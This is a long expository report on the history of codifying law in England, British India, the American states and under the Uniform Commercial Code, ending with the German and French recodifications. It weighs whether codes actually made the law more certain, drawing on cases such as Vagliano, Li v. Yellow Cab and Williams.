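In 1833, the year after Bentham died, Lord Chancellor Henry Brougham appointed a commission to gather the criminal statutes into one act and the unwritten criminal law into another, and to consider whether to combine the two. The legal philosopher John Austin, a follower of Bentham, was one of the five commissioners but soon resigned. This commission and its successor published thirteen reports by 1849 and drafted a code of crimes, but Parliament did not enact it.

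In the 1850s the government tried something smaller, a bill to put the case law on violent offenses into a statute. It consulted the judges, who opposed the bill because they thought they could adapt an unwritten rule to new facts, while a fixed definition would leave gaps that let guilty people escape. In 1861 Parliament settled for tidying up the existing criminal statutes. The act on violent offenses set the penalty for murder without defining the crime, and English lawyers still look for the definition in case law.

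Portalis had taken the opposite view of gaps in the criminal law, and would have let the accused go free.

James Fitzjames Stephen, a barrister who had spent three years drafting legislation in India, made the next serious attempt. In 1877 he published a digest of the criminal law in numbered articles, and the government asked him to turn it into a bill. Four judges revised the bill in 1879, including Stephen, who had by then joined the bench, and Lord Blackburn, who had laid down the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*.

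Their draft abolished common-law crimes but left judges free to recognize defenses not in the text, because the four feared that a complete list would lead to the conviction of someone whose excuse nobody had foreseen. Lord Chief Justice Cockburn supported codification in principle but objected that a code should contain the defenses too. The draft was reasonable as far as advance notice is concerned, because a judge who recognizes a new defense spares a defendant rather than punishing someone who had no warning. The bill made no progress before the government lost the election of 1880, and later attempts also failed. Canada enacted a criminal code based on the draft in 1892.

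### The codes of British India

The politician and historian Thomas Macaulay led the drafting of a penal code for British India in the 1830s. The colonial government enacted a revised version in 1860, and India did not replace it until 2024. *Codification in the Common Law* (Cartwright, 2026) lists seven other codes from 1859 to 1882, including the Indian Contract Act of 1872, which is still in force.

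Macaulay added short invented cases, called illustrations, to many sections of the penal code. Under the code, a person commits theft by moving someone's property in order to take it dishonestly and without consent. One illustration shows that this includes getting an animal to follow you. A man puts bait in his pocket so that another man's dog will follow him. If he means to take the dog dishonestly, he commits theft as soon as it begins to follow. Under the common law, lawyers would normally have had to wait for a court to rule on such a case.

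Codification was easier in India because officials could legislate without an elected parliament. In *Codification and the Common Law*, Skinner (2009) largely sets aside the colonial codes, reasoning that their unique context makes it hard to draw lessons from them. The codes do at least show that drafters could put much of the common law into numbered sections, and that judges trained in the common law could apply those sections for generations.

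### How to read a codifying act: *Bank of England v Vagliano*

Mackenzie Chalmers drafted three English acts that Parliament expressly described as codifying, on bills of exchange (1882), the sale of goods (1893) and marine insurance (1906). According to Skinner, merchants and lawyers had complained that commercial law was scattered across too many sources. Chalmers condensed about 2,500 cases on bills of exchange into an act of 100 sections.

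A bill of exchange is a written order from one person, the drawer, telling another to pay money to a third, the payee. Once the second person has signed the bill to accept it, they must pay it. If the bill names a payee, only that person, or someone to whom they have signed it over, can collect the money. If it is payable to bearer, whoever holds the bill can collect.

In 1887 a clerk of the London merchant Vagliano forged 43 bills. He made them look as if a regular correspondent in Odessa had drawn them in favor of Petridi & Co., a real firm in Constantinople. Vagliano accepted them, believing them genuine. The clerk then forged Petridi's signature and collected £71,500 in cash from the Bank of England, where Vagliano had his account. Vagliano said the bank had paid the wrong person and should bear the loss.

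The bank relied on section 7 of the 1882 act, which allows a bill to be treated as payable to bearer if the payee is "a fictitious or non-existing person". Under the old case law, someone who had accepted a bill was bound by this rule only if they knew the payee was fictitious, and Vagliano had not known. The section didn't mention knowledge, but most of the Court of Appeal read the old requirement into it and decided for Vagliano.

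In 1891 the House of Lords reversed that decision, with two judges dissenting. Lord Herschell said that a court should start with the natural meaning of a codifying act's words, without first asking what the law used to be. If judges started with the old law and tried to make the words fit it, he said, the act would be almost useless, since its purpose was to save lawyers from "roaming over a vast number of authorities". Judges could still turn to earlier cases if a provision was doubtful or a word had acquired a technical meaning.

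This gave the text more weight than the Court of Appeal had. A banker who read section 7 could now rely on the fact that it did not require knowledge, but would hardly have guessed that a real firm could be "fictitious". The majority thought it could, because whoever had put Petridi's name on the bills never meant the firm to be paid. The act settled one question that the old cases had answered differently, but its wording raised another on which senior judges disagreed.

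The Sale of Goods Act 1893 expressly preserved common-law rules that were consistent with it, and Cartwright reports that courts went on citing earlier cases to interpret it. By contrast, Skinner describes a 2005 decision in which the House of Lords refused to rely on earlier case law to interpret the Arbitration Act 1996, which restates the law on private settlement of disputes.

### The Law Commission's two codes

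Gerald Gardiner, the Lord Chancellor who announced in 1966 that the House of Lords could overrule its own earlier decisions, had set up another route to legal change the year before. The Law Commissions Act 1965 created one permanent body to review the law of England and Wales and another for Scotland, and codification was among their duties. In a book he co-edited before taking office, Gardiner had defined codification as putting all the law on a subject into one statute or a small collection of statutes.

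A contract code was one of the English commission's first projects. By 1972 it had preliminary drafts covering all of the general law of contract. That year the Scottish commission withdrew from the joint project, and the English one suspended its own work. Cartwright quotes its explanation that a draft code was not the best way to start a discussion of particular defects, and that the commission should first decide which principles needed changing. It promised to reconsider a code after that, but it never has. Harvey McGregor, the consultant who had drafted the code, published it in Milan in 1993.

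The Law Commission began work on a criminal code for England and Wales in the late 1960s and published a full draft bill with a commentary in 1989, but no government carried it through Parliament. In 2008 the commission dropped the code from its program and said that it would simplify particular areas of criminal law first. It still thought codification desirable, but the common law was as complex as it had been in 1965, and Parliament was adding new statutes to old ones "with bewildering speed". Parliament did enact a Sentencing Code in 2020, but it covers only sentencing.

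### Why did the English codes fail?

Resistance from the legal profession explains a good deal, especially in the nineteenth century, when the government consulted the judges and they refused to support codification. Skinner describes similar resistance in Canada, where a small team of experts wrote a code of evidence in the 1970s with little outside consultation and presented it without notes or references. Academics admired it, but judges and practicing lawyers feared it would end precedent, and legislators abandoned it within about a year. By contrast, judges and leading barristers helped draft the English arbitration act, and the profession welcomed it.

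Shortage of parliamentary time is a less convincing explanation. Codes win few votes and take many hours to debate, and Skinner adds that amending one clause by clause can spoil its coherence. But Parliament got around these problems for the rewriting of the tax statutes, which began in 1995, by sending the bills to a joint committee of both houses on the understanding that they would not change policy. It also passed the Companies Act 2006, then the longest statute in British history, because businesses and the government both wanted it. Time seems to have been short mainly for codes that few people outside the Law Commission were asking for.

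Other lawyers doubted that a code would be clearer. Cartwright says that the wider a code's scope, the more loosely its drafters have to word it. He adds that English judges are used to reading statutes closely and developing general principles from cases, so nobody could be sure how they would treat a broadly worded contract code. The objection is serious, but English lawyers sometimes made it too easily. According to Masferrer's *French Codification and Codiphobia*, the German scholar Hein Kötz noticed in the 1970s that opponents assumed an English code would resemble a Continental one, and described the Continental codes as if they were all alike.

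Andrew Burrows, whose count of overruled precedents appeared at the start of this report, wrote in 1997 that he had "too much faith in the judiciary" to want widespread legislation in areas of common law other than criminal law. Mary Arden, who then chaired the Law Commission, answered that a code could settle a doubtful point without anyone having to wait for a case.

Cartwright's account of the law on misrepresentation, meaning false statements that lead someone to make a contract, supports Arden. The Court of Appeal said in one case that the authorities on some points were in such disarray that only the Supreme Court could reconcile them. The Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal, but the parties settled before the hearing because they had no reason to keep paying lawyers to clarify the law for everyone else.

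### Field's procedure code

David Dudley Field (1805–1894), one of the richest lawyers in the United States, spent half his life trying to codify American law, starting with procedure. In the New York courts of the 1840s, a plaintiff had to choose the correct form of action, a category of claim with its own technical wording. Someone hit by a log as it was thrown into the road had to sue in "trespass", while someone who tripped over it afterwards had to sue in "case". A plaintiff who chose wrongly could lose a good claim. Courts of law and courts of equity, which gave different remedies, also followed separate procedures.

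New York's code of 1848, which Field did most to draft, replaced all this with a single civil action. The plaintiff had to state the facts in ordinary language, clearly enough for "a person of common understanding" to follow. Missouri copied the code in 1849, and California followed in 1851 at the urging of Field's brother Stephen, who sat in its legislature. By the end of the century a majority of states had such codes. The historians Funk and Mullen have traced the borrowing by comparing the texts by computer.

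Lawyers could now better predict whether a court would throw out a claim because of its form. But New York's code did not remain stable. The 1848 code had 391 sections, and by 1880 the legislature had replaced it with one of more than 3,000.

### Field against Carter

In 1857 New York appointed Field and two other commissioners to codify the rest of its law, and they finished in 1865. Morriss, Burnham and Nelson (2000), in *Debating the Field Civil Code 105 Years Late*, recount that the legislature passed the code twice and the governor vetoed it each time. Field went to the state capital every year in the 1880s to argue for it. His main opponent was James Coolidge Carter, an equally prominent lawyer, who wrote an 1884 pamphlet against the code for a committee of the New York City bar association. Almost all of the state's bar sided with Carter.

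Field argued that people could not know the common law because judges had scattered it through thousands of volumes of conflicting decisions, and that a judge without a written rule could decide by whim. He dismissed praise of the common law's flexibility because he thought a law that was "expansive, elastic or accommodating" was no law at all. His supporters liked to tell of French shopkeepers who settled their disputes by consulting the Napoleonic code. The story exaggerates what a shopkeeper could find in the code, which did not specify whether a careful owner was liable for a dog bite.

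Carter told New York legislators that the common law was already reasonably settled and accessible. He argued that it rested on principles of justice that ordinary people understood, and that they would find a code's precise formulas harder to follow. His main objection was that nobody can write the right rule for a transaction without knowing its facts, and the facts of future transactions are unknown. According to Mises Wire's summary of the 1884 pamphlet in *Another Problem with Legislation*, Carter thought that precedents leave a judge room to do justice, while a court must apply a statute's words literally even if the result is unjust.

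Portalis had said much the same, but in defense of a code that stated principles and left the rest to judges. Carter's argument is therefore much stronger against a code like Prussia's than against one like France's. Carter also claimed both that the common law was settled enough to plan by and that judges adapted it to each new set of facts. These claims conflict, because the parties to a case could not know the result beforehand if judges were adapting the law to it.

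Field's code was less certain than he claimed. He wanted it to displace the common law wherever it applied, but it could not cover everything. Skinner reports that when the code did not cover a case, Field would have let the judge reason by analogy from it, go back to the common law or follow natural justice. Field did not rank these options, so a lawyer advising on such a case would have had to guess which one the judge would choose.

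The law has kept developing under later codes, despite the fear that a written text would stop it. Rosen (1994), in *What Has Happened to the Common Law?*, studied the piecemeal codification of American law over the previous 75 years and found that the law had continued to change and judges had kept the discretion they needed. Lawyers already had some idea from California of how judges might keep that discretion.

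### California's code becomes a summary of the common law

California enacted all four of Field's codes, including the civil code, in 1872. The state had belonged to Mexico until 1848 and had little settled case law, so a ready-made body of law appealed to its legislators.

The code contained some unfamiliar terms and left its relationship to the common law unclear. One section barred courts from applying the traditional rule of reading statutes narrowly when they departed from the common law. The next required courts to treat provisions substantially the same as the common law as continuations of it, not as new law. A judge reading the first section might treat the code as a fresh start, but under the second, judges had to know the old law to tell which provisions were new.

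In 1884 John Norton Pomeroy, a law professor in San Francisco, argued in a series of articles that the code was too incomplete and too loosely worded to stand on its own. He urged judges to read every provision as stating the common-law rule unless its language clearly showed an intention to change it. The California Supreme Court endorsed his approach in 1888. Three years later Lord Herschell told English judges to do nearly the reverse, starting with the statute's words and consulting the old law only if in doubt.

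Pomeroy's method helped lawyers at first, because they could keep using the precedents they knew. But it made the law harder to learn from the code, since a plain sentence might have a meaning found only in the cases. Skinner, citing Morriss's *Codification and Right Answers* (1999), concludes that the code lost its standing as an authoritative source and did not significantly influence the development of California law.

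The judges did not always use the method consistently. Section 1714 of the civil code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, but for decades California courts followed common-law rules under which an occupier owed less care to a social guest than to a customer. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), James Rowland was a guest who had badly cut his hand on a cracked bathroom tap that his host had known about. The state supreme court largely abandoned such distinctions between visitors because section 1714 did not contain them. A lawyer might have concluded that the code's text now outweighed the earlier cases.

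### *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975)

In November 1968 Nga Li turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic in Los Angeles to reach a gas station. A taxi going too fast entered the intersection on a yellow light and hit her car. The trial judge found both drivers careless and awarded Li nothing. Under the common-law rule of contributory negligence, an injured person whose own carelessness contributed to the accident could recover nothing, with a few exceptions.

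Section 1714 says that careless people are responsible for the injuries they cause to others, "except so far as" the injured person brought the injury on themselves through their own lack of care. There were three ways to deal with these words:

- The court could read "so far as" literally, as an instruction to reduce the damages in proportion to the victim's share of the fault. Li would then win under the code's own text.
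- It could read the section as enacting the rule of contributory negligence, as the taxi company argued. Only the legislature could then change the rule.
- It could read the section as a statement of the common law in 1872, which judges remained free to develop.

The court rejected the literal reading because the notes of the commissioners who prepared the code showed that they had meant to state the existing common law. But it also refused to leave any change to the legislature. The lawmakers of 1872, it held, had intended to set out common-law principles in an orderly form with a view to "continuing judicial evolution". The judges then replaced contributory negligence with comparative negligence, which reduces an injured person's damages by their share of the fault. For a loss of $10,000, the change works out as follows:

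| Injured person's share of the fault | Damages under the old rule | Damages under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 10% | $0 | $9,000 |
| 40% | $0 | $6,000 |
| 90% | $0 | $1,000 |

The court had decided that the section did not mean what its words most naturally suggest, but it then adopted that same result. Justice William Clark dissented, saying that the legislature had put the old rule into a statute and that the legislature should choose any replacement.

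The new rule is fairer, and it may have been closer to what juries were already doing. The court remarked that juries often ignored the old rule and reduced the damages instead. If so, the old rule had been a poor guide to verdicts, although the taxi company had won under it at trial.

The company could not have known in 1968 that a court would judge the collision by a rule announced in 1975. The judges limited the disruption by applying the new rule, apart from Li's own case, only to retrials and to trials that had not yet begun when their decision became final. Two people hurt in identical accidents on the same day in 1973 could therefore receive very different sums if one got to trial sooner, even though the words about fault in section 1714 stayed the same throughout.

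### Did the western codes make the law more certain?

Montana enacted its version of Field's codes in 1895, and Morriss has studied how that happened. The state's early statutes were chaotic, partly because Congress had annulled the acts of some territorial legislatures. Codes seemed likely to bring order and make the state look modern. Wilbur Sanders, a Montana politician, said that a citizen with little money needed only three books: a dictionary, the civil code and the family Bible.

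Montana's legislature passed an estimated 784,000 words of law in 42 days, with almost no debate. Supporters assured members that the codes merely collected existing rules, but people later found many important changes. Montanans were upset to learn that stealing a horse or a cow was now only petty theft. So the codes at first unsettled the law. Morriss compared the Montana civil code line by line with the New York drafts and the California version and found few substantive differences. He also thinks Field's code failed to end American lawyers' attachment to the common law, even in the states that enacted it.

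In 2000 the *Montana Law Review* invited two lawyers to debate whether the state should repeal the code, with Morriss as moderator. James Nelson, a judge of the Montana Supreme Court, defended the code. He said that anyone who reads a section knows what the law is, and that a neighbor who reads it knows the same thing. He also believed the code had prevented many lawsuits by settling questions in advance, but he gave no figures.

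Scott Burnham, a law professor, counted citations in the state supreme court's opinions since 1979. The court had cited the code's definition of consideration, meaning what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise, in 22 cases and had decided questions about consideration without citing it in 12 others. For the section on mistakes in contracts, the figures were 15 and 11. Together, the court had left out the relevant section in 23 of 60 cases, or 38 percent. Burnham was arguing for repeal and chose both sections himself, and a court can reach the result a section requires without mentioning it. But if the state's highest court often decides such cases without citing the code, a citizen who reads only the code cannot be confident how the court will rule.

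Burnham also argued that judges make mistakes when they read a section without its common-law background. Suppose a creditor agrees to accept $300 to settle a $500 debt. At common law the creditor could still demand the other $200, because the debtor had given nothing new in return. The code made such a settlement binding if the creditor accepted it in writing. In 1986 the Montana Supreme Court took this to mean that every settlement of this kind must be in writing, even if the debtor offers something extra. Burnham blames the code for the error, but the section contains no such requirement. Following Lord Herschell's advice to begin with the natural meaning of the words would have prevented the mistake just as well as knowing the old cases.

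Some sections of Montana's code were out of date. Burnham (2006), in *Let's Repeal the Field Code!*, counts 766 of Field's provisions still scattered through the state's statutes, 152 of them in the part on contracts. One provided that a sale carries no implied warranty, which is a promise about quality that the law adds automatically. The Uniform Commercial Code, which Montana had also enacted, does imply a warranty when goods are bought from a merchant who deals in them. The newer act prevails for goods, but a buyer who found only Field's section would get the wrong answer. California's legislature had updated its code more often, while Montana's had left much of its contract law as Field wrote it in the 1860s. This made Montana's text stable but not always a reliable guide to the law in force.

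Only one comparison in the debate looked at a state without such a code. Robert Natelson, a Montana law professor who had practiced in Colorado, studied restrictive covenants, which are promises about the use of land that bind later owners. Montana had code sections on them, while Colorado had only case law. To see whether the code had kept disputes out of court, Natelson searched for Colorado appeals on the subject and found fewer than in Montana, although Colorado had more people. He also judged Colorado's law to be at least as clear and predictable. His search covered one narrow subject in two states, and he relied partly on his own experience as a lawyer. The number of appeals also depends on how many landowners use such covenants and can afford to fight over them. Still, if the code had made this part of the law much more certain, Montana's landowners should have had fewer reasons to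 appeal.

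## Can a code be built on flexible standards and official comments?

New York turned down Field's civil code in the 1880s, but in 1962 it enacted the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC). Its drafters largely shared Carter's doubts about fixing rules for future transactions. They wrote many provisions as broad standards for judges to fill in from merchants' practice, and they added official comments explaining each provision's purpose. This let judges apply the text to deals the drafters had never imagined, but merchants sometimes had to go to court to learn how it applied to their own deals.

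### Who drafts the Code and who enacts it

The Uniform Law Commission and the American Law Institute write the Code together, but neither has the power to legislate. The commission consists of lawyers appointed by the states, and the institute is a private association of judges, practicing lawyers and professors. A George Mason University library guide explains that each state may enact their text whole, in part or with its own variations. Pennsylvania was the first to do so, in 1953. Every other state has since enacted most of the Code, although Louisiana has never adopted the article on sales.

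The latest amendments, from 2022, show how slowly a change can spread. They add rules for digital assets such as cryptocurrencies and change how the sales article treats contracts that combine goods with services. When a contractor supplied and installed a faulty furnace, for example, most courts used to apply the sales article only if goods, rather than services, were the main purpose of the deal. Under the amendments, the article covers at least the goods part of nearly every such contract, according to an abstract by the law professor Jennifer Martin in Legal Theory Blog's *Martin on Remedial Pathways, Hybrid Transactions, and the UCC* (2026).

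About two thirds of the states have enacted the 2022 amendments, though not always in the same words. Morgan Lewis' *New York Enacts 2022 UCC Amendments Creating New Regime for Digital Assets* (2025) counted 33 states, including New York, and the District of Columbia. A month later, Carter Ledyard & Milburn's *Enactment Of The Digital Assets Amendments* (2026) counted 34 states. New York's version took effect in June 2026 and, as Herrick's *New York UCC Amendments Now in Effect* (2026) notes, departs from the model text. A company that trades nationwide therefore still has to check which version each state applies.

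### Llewellyn's design

Karl Llewellyn, the Code's principal drafter, was a legal realist. The realists thought judges respond to the facts of a case at least as much as to the words of a rule. Llewellyn wanted the reason for each provision to be plain, so that judges in different states would pursue the same purpose in cases nobody had foreseen. Where trades differed, he preferred a standard to a number. For example, if a contract sets no delivery date, the seller must deliver within a "reasonable time", which may be hours for strawberries and weeks for steel beams.

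In an early draft of the Uniform Commercial Code, panels of merchants would have settled questions of commercial practice. The drafters dropped that idea, so ordinary judges and juries have to learn from witnesses what merchants do. Kamp's *Downtown Code* (2001) describes the finished Code as the product of two conflicting visions of commercial law, only one of which relied on trades to regulate themselves under judges' supervision.

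Section 1-103 requires judges to read the Code liberally, to simplify and modernize commercial law, to let commercial practices grow through custom and agreement, and to make the law uniform among the states. The common law on matters such as fraud and mistake still applies unless the Code displaces it. This was an improvement on Field, who had never ranked the sources a judge should turn to in cases his code did not cover. In the original comment, reprinted in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, the drafters call the Code "semi-permanent" and expect its law to be "developed by the courts" as circumstances change. In 2001 they replaced "developed" with "applied".

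Under Section 1-303, a judge may interpret or supplement a contract's written terms by looking at how the parties have carried out the contract, how they dealt with each other before, and what is usual in their trade. A trade usage need not be ancient or universal. According to the drafters' comments, reprinted in the D.C. Code's *Course of performance, course of dealing, and usage of trade* (2019), it is enough that "the great majority of decent dealers" currently follow it. The written terms prevail only if the judge cannot reasonably reconcile them with these practices.

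That exception can leave a party unsure whether even the figures in a signed contract are binding. Columbia Nitrogen had promised to buy at least 31,000 tons of phosphate a year from Royster, a fertilizer manufacturer, at a stated price. The market price then collapsed, and Columbia ordered only about a tenth of that amount. It wanted to call witnesses to say that fertilizer companies treated such prices and quantities as only projections. The trial judge refused to hear them, but in 1971 a federal appeals court ordered a new trial because the contract did not expressly exclude such evidence.

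Section 1-304 requires everyone to perform and enforce contracts in good faith. Its wording has stayed essentially the same since the first version of the Code, but the duty has grown because the meaning of good faith has broadened. CALI's *Official Comments to Article 1* reprints a comment that traces the change. At first, good faith generally meant only honesty, though merchants who bought and sold goods also had to observe reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. The drafters extended this stricter test to one article after another, and honesty alone is now enough only under the article on letters of credit.

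Finally, section 2-302 lets judges refuse to enforce a contract or clause that they find "unconscionable", a word the Code does not define.

### What the official comments add

Bentham wanted legislatures to print their reasons beside the rules, and the official comments come close to this. After most sections, the drafters list the earlier statutes they drew on, explain what they changed and why, and often describe a case or two. But state legislatures usually enact only the sections, so the comments do not bind judges as the text does. The 1952 version expressly allowed judges to consult the comments but provided that the text would prevail in a conflict. The sponsors later deleted that provision, but judges continued to rely on the comments. Tennessee went further with a statute, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Construction of Chapters 1-9 to Promote Their Purposes and Policies*, that makes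 the comments evidence of a section's purpose in any dispute about its meaning.

An official comment can spare people a lawsuit by answering a question the code's text leaves open. The text on good faith does not specify whether someone can sue for bad faith alone, without alleging a breach of another duty in the contract. The comment says they cannot. A federal court reached the same conclusion for Hawaii when it dismissed such a claim, according to a case note in the Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Obligation of good faith*.

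Oklahoma's supreme court took the opposite view in 1996, indicating that a breach of good faith could support a separate claim in tort, a civil wrong independent of the contract. According to a state comment printed with the *Oklahoma Statutes*, title 12A, section 1-304, this contradicted a commentary from the Code's own editorial board. Oklahoma's legislature overruled the court by amending the section in 2009. The court struck down the amending act in 2013, and the legislature restored the change the same year. The current text, in the Oklahoma Statutes' *Obligation of good faith* (2023), provides that bad faith "shall not give rise to a separate tort cause of action". For years, the same enacted sentence could therefore lead to different results in two states, despite the comment.

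Comments can also mislead. An early comment to section 1-103 said that the common law continued to apply unless the Code "explicitly" displaced it. Some courts therefore allowed claims that conflicted with the Code's purposes but not with any of its sections. The drafters admitted the mistake in a new comment, which appears in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Implement the Uniform Law Conference Suggested Updates* (2009). Under the corrected view, the common law may supplement the Code but not defeat its purposes. This makes sense as policy, but a lawyer must now work out those purposes before advising whether a common-law claim survives.

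The Permanent Editorial Board for the UCC, which the Code's two sponsors set up to maintain it, can revise the comments without asking any legislature. According to its *Report on Official Text of the Uniform Commercial Code* (2024), the board may issue commentary to state a preferred answer where courts disagree. This can settle a doubt before the next dispute arises, but nobody elected the board's members to make law. The board has also had trouble keeping up with its own revisions. In its *Official Text of the Uniform Commercial Code* (2025), it corrected comments to eleven articles, and many of those comments still referred to sections that had moved or changed.

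Walt (2017), in *Presumptuous Comments and Their Place in Article 9*, accepts that courts treat comments much like legal authority, but objects to those that dictate a result the enacted text doesn't contain. Such a comment may well make the outcome easier to predict, but only for readers who know that judges will follow it. Someone who reads only the statute will get the wrong answer.

### Unconscionability in the text, the comment and the cases

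The text of the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-302* mostly establishes who decides whether a contract or clause is unconscionable, and how. The judge, not the jury, decides, and considers the contract as it stood when the parties made it. Both sides may present evidence about its commercial setting. If the judge finds unconscionability, the judge may refuse to enforce the whole contract, strike out the offending clause or limit its effect.

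According to the comment, which is printed in the D.C. Code, the aim is to prevent "oppression and unfair surprise" but not to undo a bargain merely because one side was stronger. The comment also describes ten earlier cases. In one, a contract gave a buyer of catsup only a limited time to complain, and the court refused to apply the limit to defects that nobody could find without a microscope. A food wholesaler could learn from that case, but most of the ten concern sales between businesses and offer little help to a store that sells to poor customers on credit.

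Between 1957 and 1962, Ora Lee Williams bought household goods in installments from a furniture store in Washington. The small print let the store keep its claim on every item until she had paid for all of them, so when she fell behind on a stereo, it tried to take back her earlier purchases too. In 1965 a federal appeals court held that a contract could be unconscionable if one side had no meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favored the other. Congress had enacted section 2-302 for the District only after Williams signed, so the judges adopted the doctrine as common law and sent the case back for trial. The store therefore had neither the statute nor the court's test to guide it when it wrote its contracts.

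Courts settled other points later. *Sales and Leases Outline*, a study guide, notes that courts generally treat unconscionability only as a defense, so a victim can resist enforcement but cannot sue for damages. Courts also applied the doctrine beyond the sale of goods. According to a comment published by the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes, the section has become part of the common law, and the state's supreme court relied on it by analogy in a 1976 case against a telephone company.

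Swanson (2001), in *Unconscionable Quandary*, calls the undefined concept of unconscionability a "wild card in contract law". This seems fair for a new kind of clause, but lawyers can now use decided cases to advise on familiar clauses, as German lawyers can on good faith.

### Do merchants want courts to follow custom?

Llewellyn assumed that judges who followed trade custom would give merchants the results they expected. Bernstein tested this in *Merchant law in a merchant court* by studying the National Grain and Feed Association, whose members take their disputes to arbitrators from their own trade, much like the merchant panels Llewellyn had once wanted. The arbitrators knew the customs at least as well as any witness, yet they preferred to apply the association's written rules and the words of the contract.

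Bernstein's explanation is that merchants behave differently while they are getting along. A buyer may accept late deliveries for years to keep a good supplier, but still want the right to insist on the agreed date if the relationship breaks down. If a court treats this patience as part of the contract, the buyer has a reason to be less patient. The Code allows merchants to reserve their rights expressly, but they have to think of doing so.

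Bernstein also questioned whether there were many uniform customs to follow. In *The Questionable Empirical Basis of Article 2's Incorporation Strategy* (1999), she examined how trade associations, including those of hay and silk merchants, tried to write down their customs around 1900, and found that merchants in the same trade often disagreed about what the custom was. In a later study of reported cases, she found that the parties seldom proved a trade usage with objective evidence. If the only witnesses are employees of the two companies, a merchant can hardly predict which custom the jury will find.

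Robert Scott concluded more broadly in *Rethinking The Uniformity Norm In Commercial Law* that the pursuit of uniformity and predictability had instead produced "variety and greater contracting risk". He blamed both the Code's constant appeal to commercial reasonableness and the attempt to bring a civil-law method into a common-law system that was working well. When a common-law court interprets a standard clause, everyone else who uses the clause learns what it means. They learn much less if the meaning depends on each trade and each pair of parties.

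Gillette (2004) summarizes the defenders' reply: custom matters widely in commerce, and Bernstein has at most identified some conditions in which courts do better to ignore it. Jody Kraus and Steven Walt, whose criticism of the comments was discussed above in Walt's case, give the fullest version. They argue that judges make mistakes under any method of interpretation, and that merchants who cannot rely on custom must spend more on writing everything down. Grain traders had an association to write detailed rules for them, but many small businesses have no such association.

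The Code also lets merchants choose formal rules. They can vary the effect of most sections by agreement, and if a trade has put its usages into a written code, judges interpret that document as a question of law. Bernstein found that some merchants who could choose their judges chose strict rules, but she did not compare how often judges and arbitrators relied on custom in similar disputes, so we cannot tell from her evidence how much less predictable the courts were.

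### Why some articles are more precise than others

Some parts of the Code are vaguer than others. The article on sales relies heavily on reasonableness, while Article 9, on loans secured by goods and other movable property, contains many exact rules. In 1995 Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott offered a political explanation. They treated the Code's sponsors as "private legislatures" in which most members have no personal stake in a project, know little about how a given rule would work in practice, and depend on interest groups for information.

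Schwartz and Scott argued that if one well-organized group dominates, it can obtain precise rules that courts cannot easily turn against it. If groups compete, each can block the other's precise rule, so the drafters settle for vague wording that leaves the dispute to judges. Banks and finance companies are nearly always lenders, so they agree on what they want from Article 9. Most businesses both buy and sell, so they have less reason to unite behind one version of the sales article.

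The theory fits these two articles, but so does a simpler explanation. A bank that lends against a machine needs to know whether another lender already has a claim on it, and can't wait for a jury to decide. In a comment reprinted by the Maine Legislature, the drafters explain that lenders need "sure ways to find out" where to file their claims and where to look for others. *Llewellyn's Heirs* also doubts that the people behind uniform laws are very good at serving special interests, and describes them as amateurs compared with members of Congress. It calls Bernstein, Schwartz and Scott both Llewellyn's greatest critics and his true heirs.

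The drafters gave up a flexible standard for telling leases from loans because it had worked badly. Suppose a bakery pays for an oven in monthly installments and then goes bankrupt. The supplier can take the oven back if the contract is a true lease, but if it is really a loan, the supplier may lose out to other creditors unless it has filed a public notice. Courts used to decide which it was largely by asking what the parties had intended. According to the comment that CALI reprints, they relied on signs that were just as common in leases as in loans.

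The drafters replaced intention with economic tests to "create greater certainty". If the bakery cannot cancel and may buy the oven at the end for a token sum, such as one dollar, the contract is a loan. An option to buy at the oven's expected market value does not by itself make the contract a loan. For prices in between, the answer still depends on the facts. The drafters also considered a real case about a sausage-stuffing machine, which the customer could buy for one dollar, but only after choosing to renew the lease for four more years. They decided that a rule for it would complicate the definition too much, and left the question to the courts.

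## Can a code take in the case law that grows up around it?

The Uniform Commercial Code has an editorial board to keep it up to date. The contract articles of the French Civil Code went 212 years without a general overhaul, and by the end a person who read only the code could not tell what the law was. In 2016 the French government rewrote the articles and put much of the case law into them, which lawyers call recodification. Germany had done something similar in 2002. Both reforms made well-known doctrines easier to find, but judges soon began adding to the new texts as well.

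### How law drifts out of a code

Court decisions are one reason a code goes out of date. Legislatures also pass separate statutes on matters that the code covers badly or not at all. The Italian jurist Natalino Irti called this "decodification" in a 1979 book. He argued that special statutes on subjects such as housing and farm leases develop their own principles, until the civil code governs only what they don't cover.

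The French Civil Code of 1804, for example, gave employment two articles and treated employer and worker as equals. *Recent Revisions of the French Civil Code* (Audit, 1978) reports that officials gathered the mass of later labor legislation into a separate Labor Code, which was only a compilation. Insurance contracts, copyright and condominiums also had their own statutes. French lawyers used a commercial edition of the Civil Code that included the main related statutes and extracts from cases, and the code's own articles made up only a third of it. One scholar suggested in the 1960s that French law had become customary again, but Audit thinks this is an exaggeration.

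The French tried several times to bring their code up to date. A commission of about a hundred members began work on a new code early in the twentieth century but soon gave up, and a smaller commission started again in 1945. From 1964 the legislature revised the code part by part, beginning with the law of persons and the family. By 1978 it had reenacted nearly a third of the articles, but not those on contract law.

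### Germany writes down three doctrines

Germany had to change its law of sales by 2002 to comply with a European directive on consumer goods, and the legislature took the opportunity to revise much of the law of obligations. It moved several consumer statutes into the BGB, reversing some of the drift that Irti described. It also enacted three doctrines that the courts had developed:

| Section | What it provides |
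|---|---|
| 311(2) | People who are negotiating a contract, or are in similar business contact, already owe each other duties of care. |
| 313 | A party may demand changes to a contract, or end it, if the circumstances on which it was based change drastically. |
| 314 | Either party may end a long-term contract without notice for a compelling reason. |

In 1911, for instance, the Reichsgericht held a store liable as if under a contract when rolls of linoleum fell on a customer who had not yet bought anything. No section of the BGB covered such a case then, but section 311(2) now imposes duties from "the commencement of contract negotiations", as translated in LawEuro's *Division 3. Contractual obligations* (2021).

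Section 313 codifies the doctrine that courts developed from the good-faith clause after the inflation of the 1920s. *Introducing imprévision into French contract law* (Lutzi, 2016) explains that the legislature wanted to put the doctrine into statute without changing its content. The main change is that a party must now invoke the doctrine, whereas judges could previously apply it on their own initiative.

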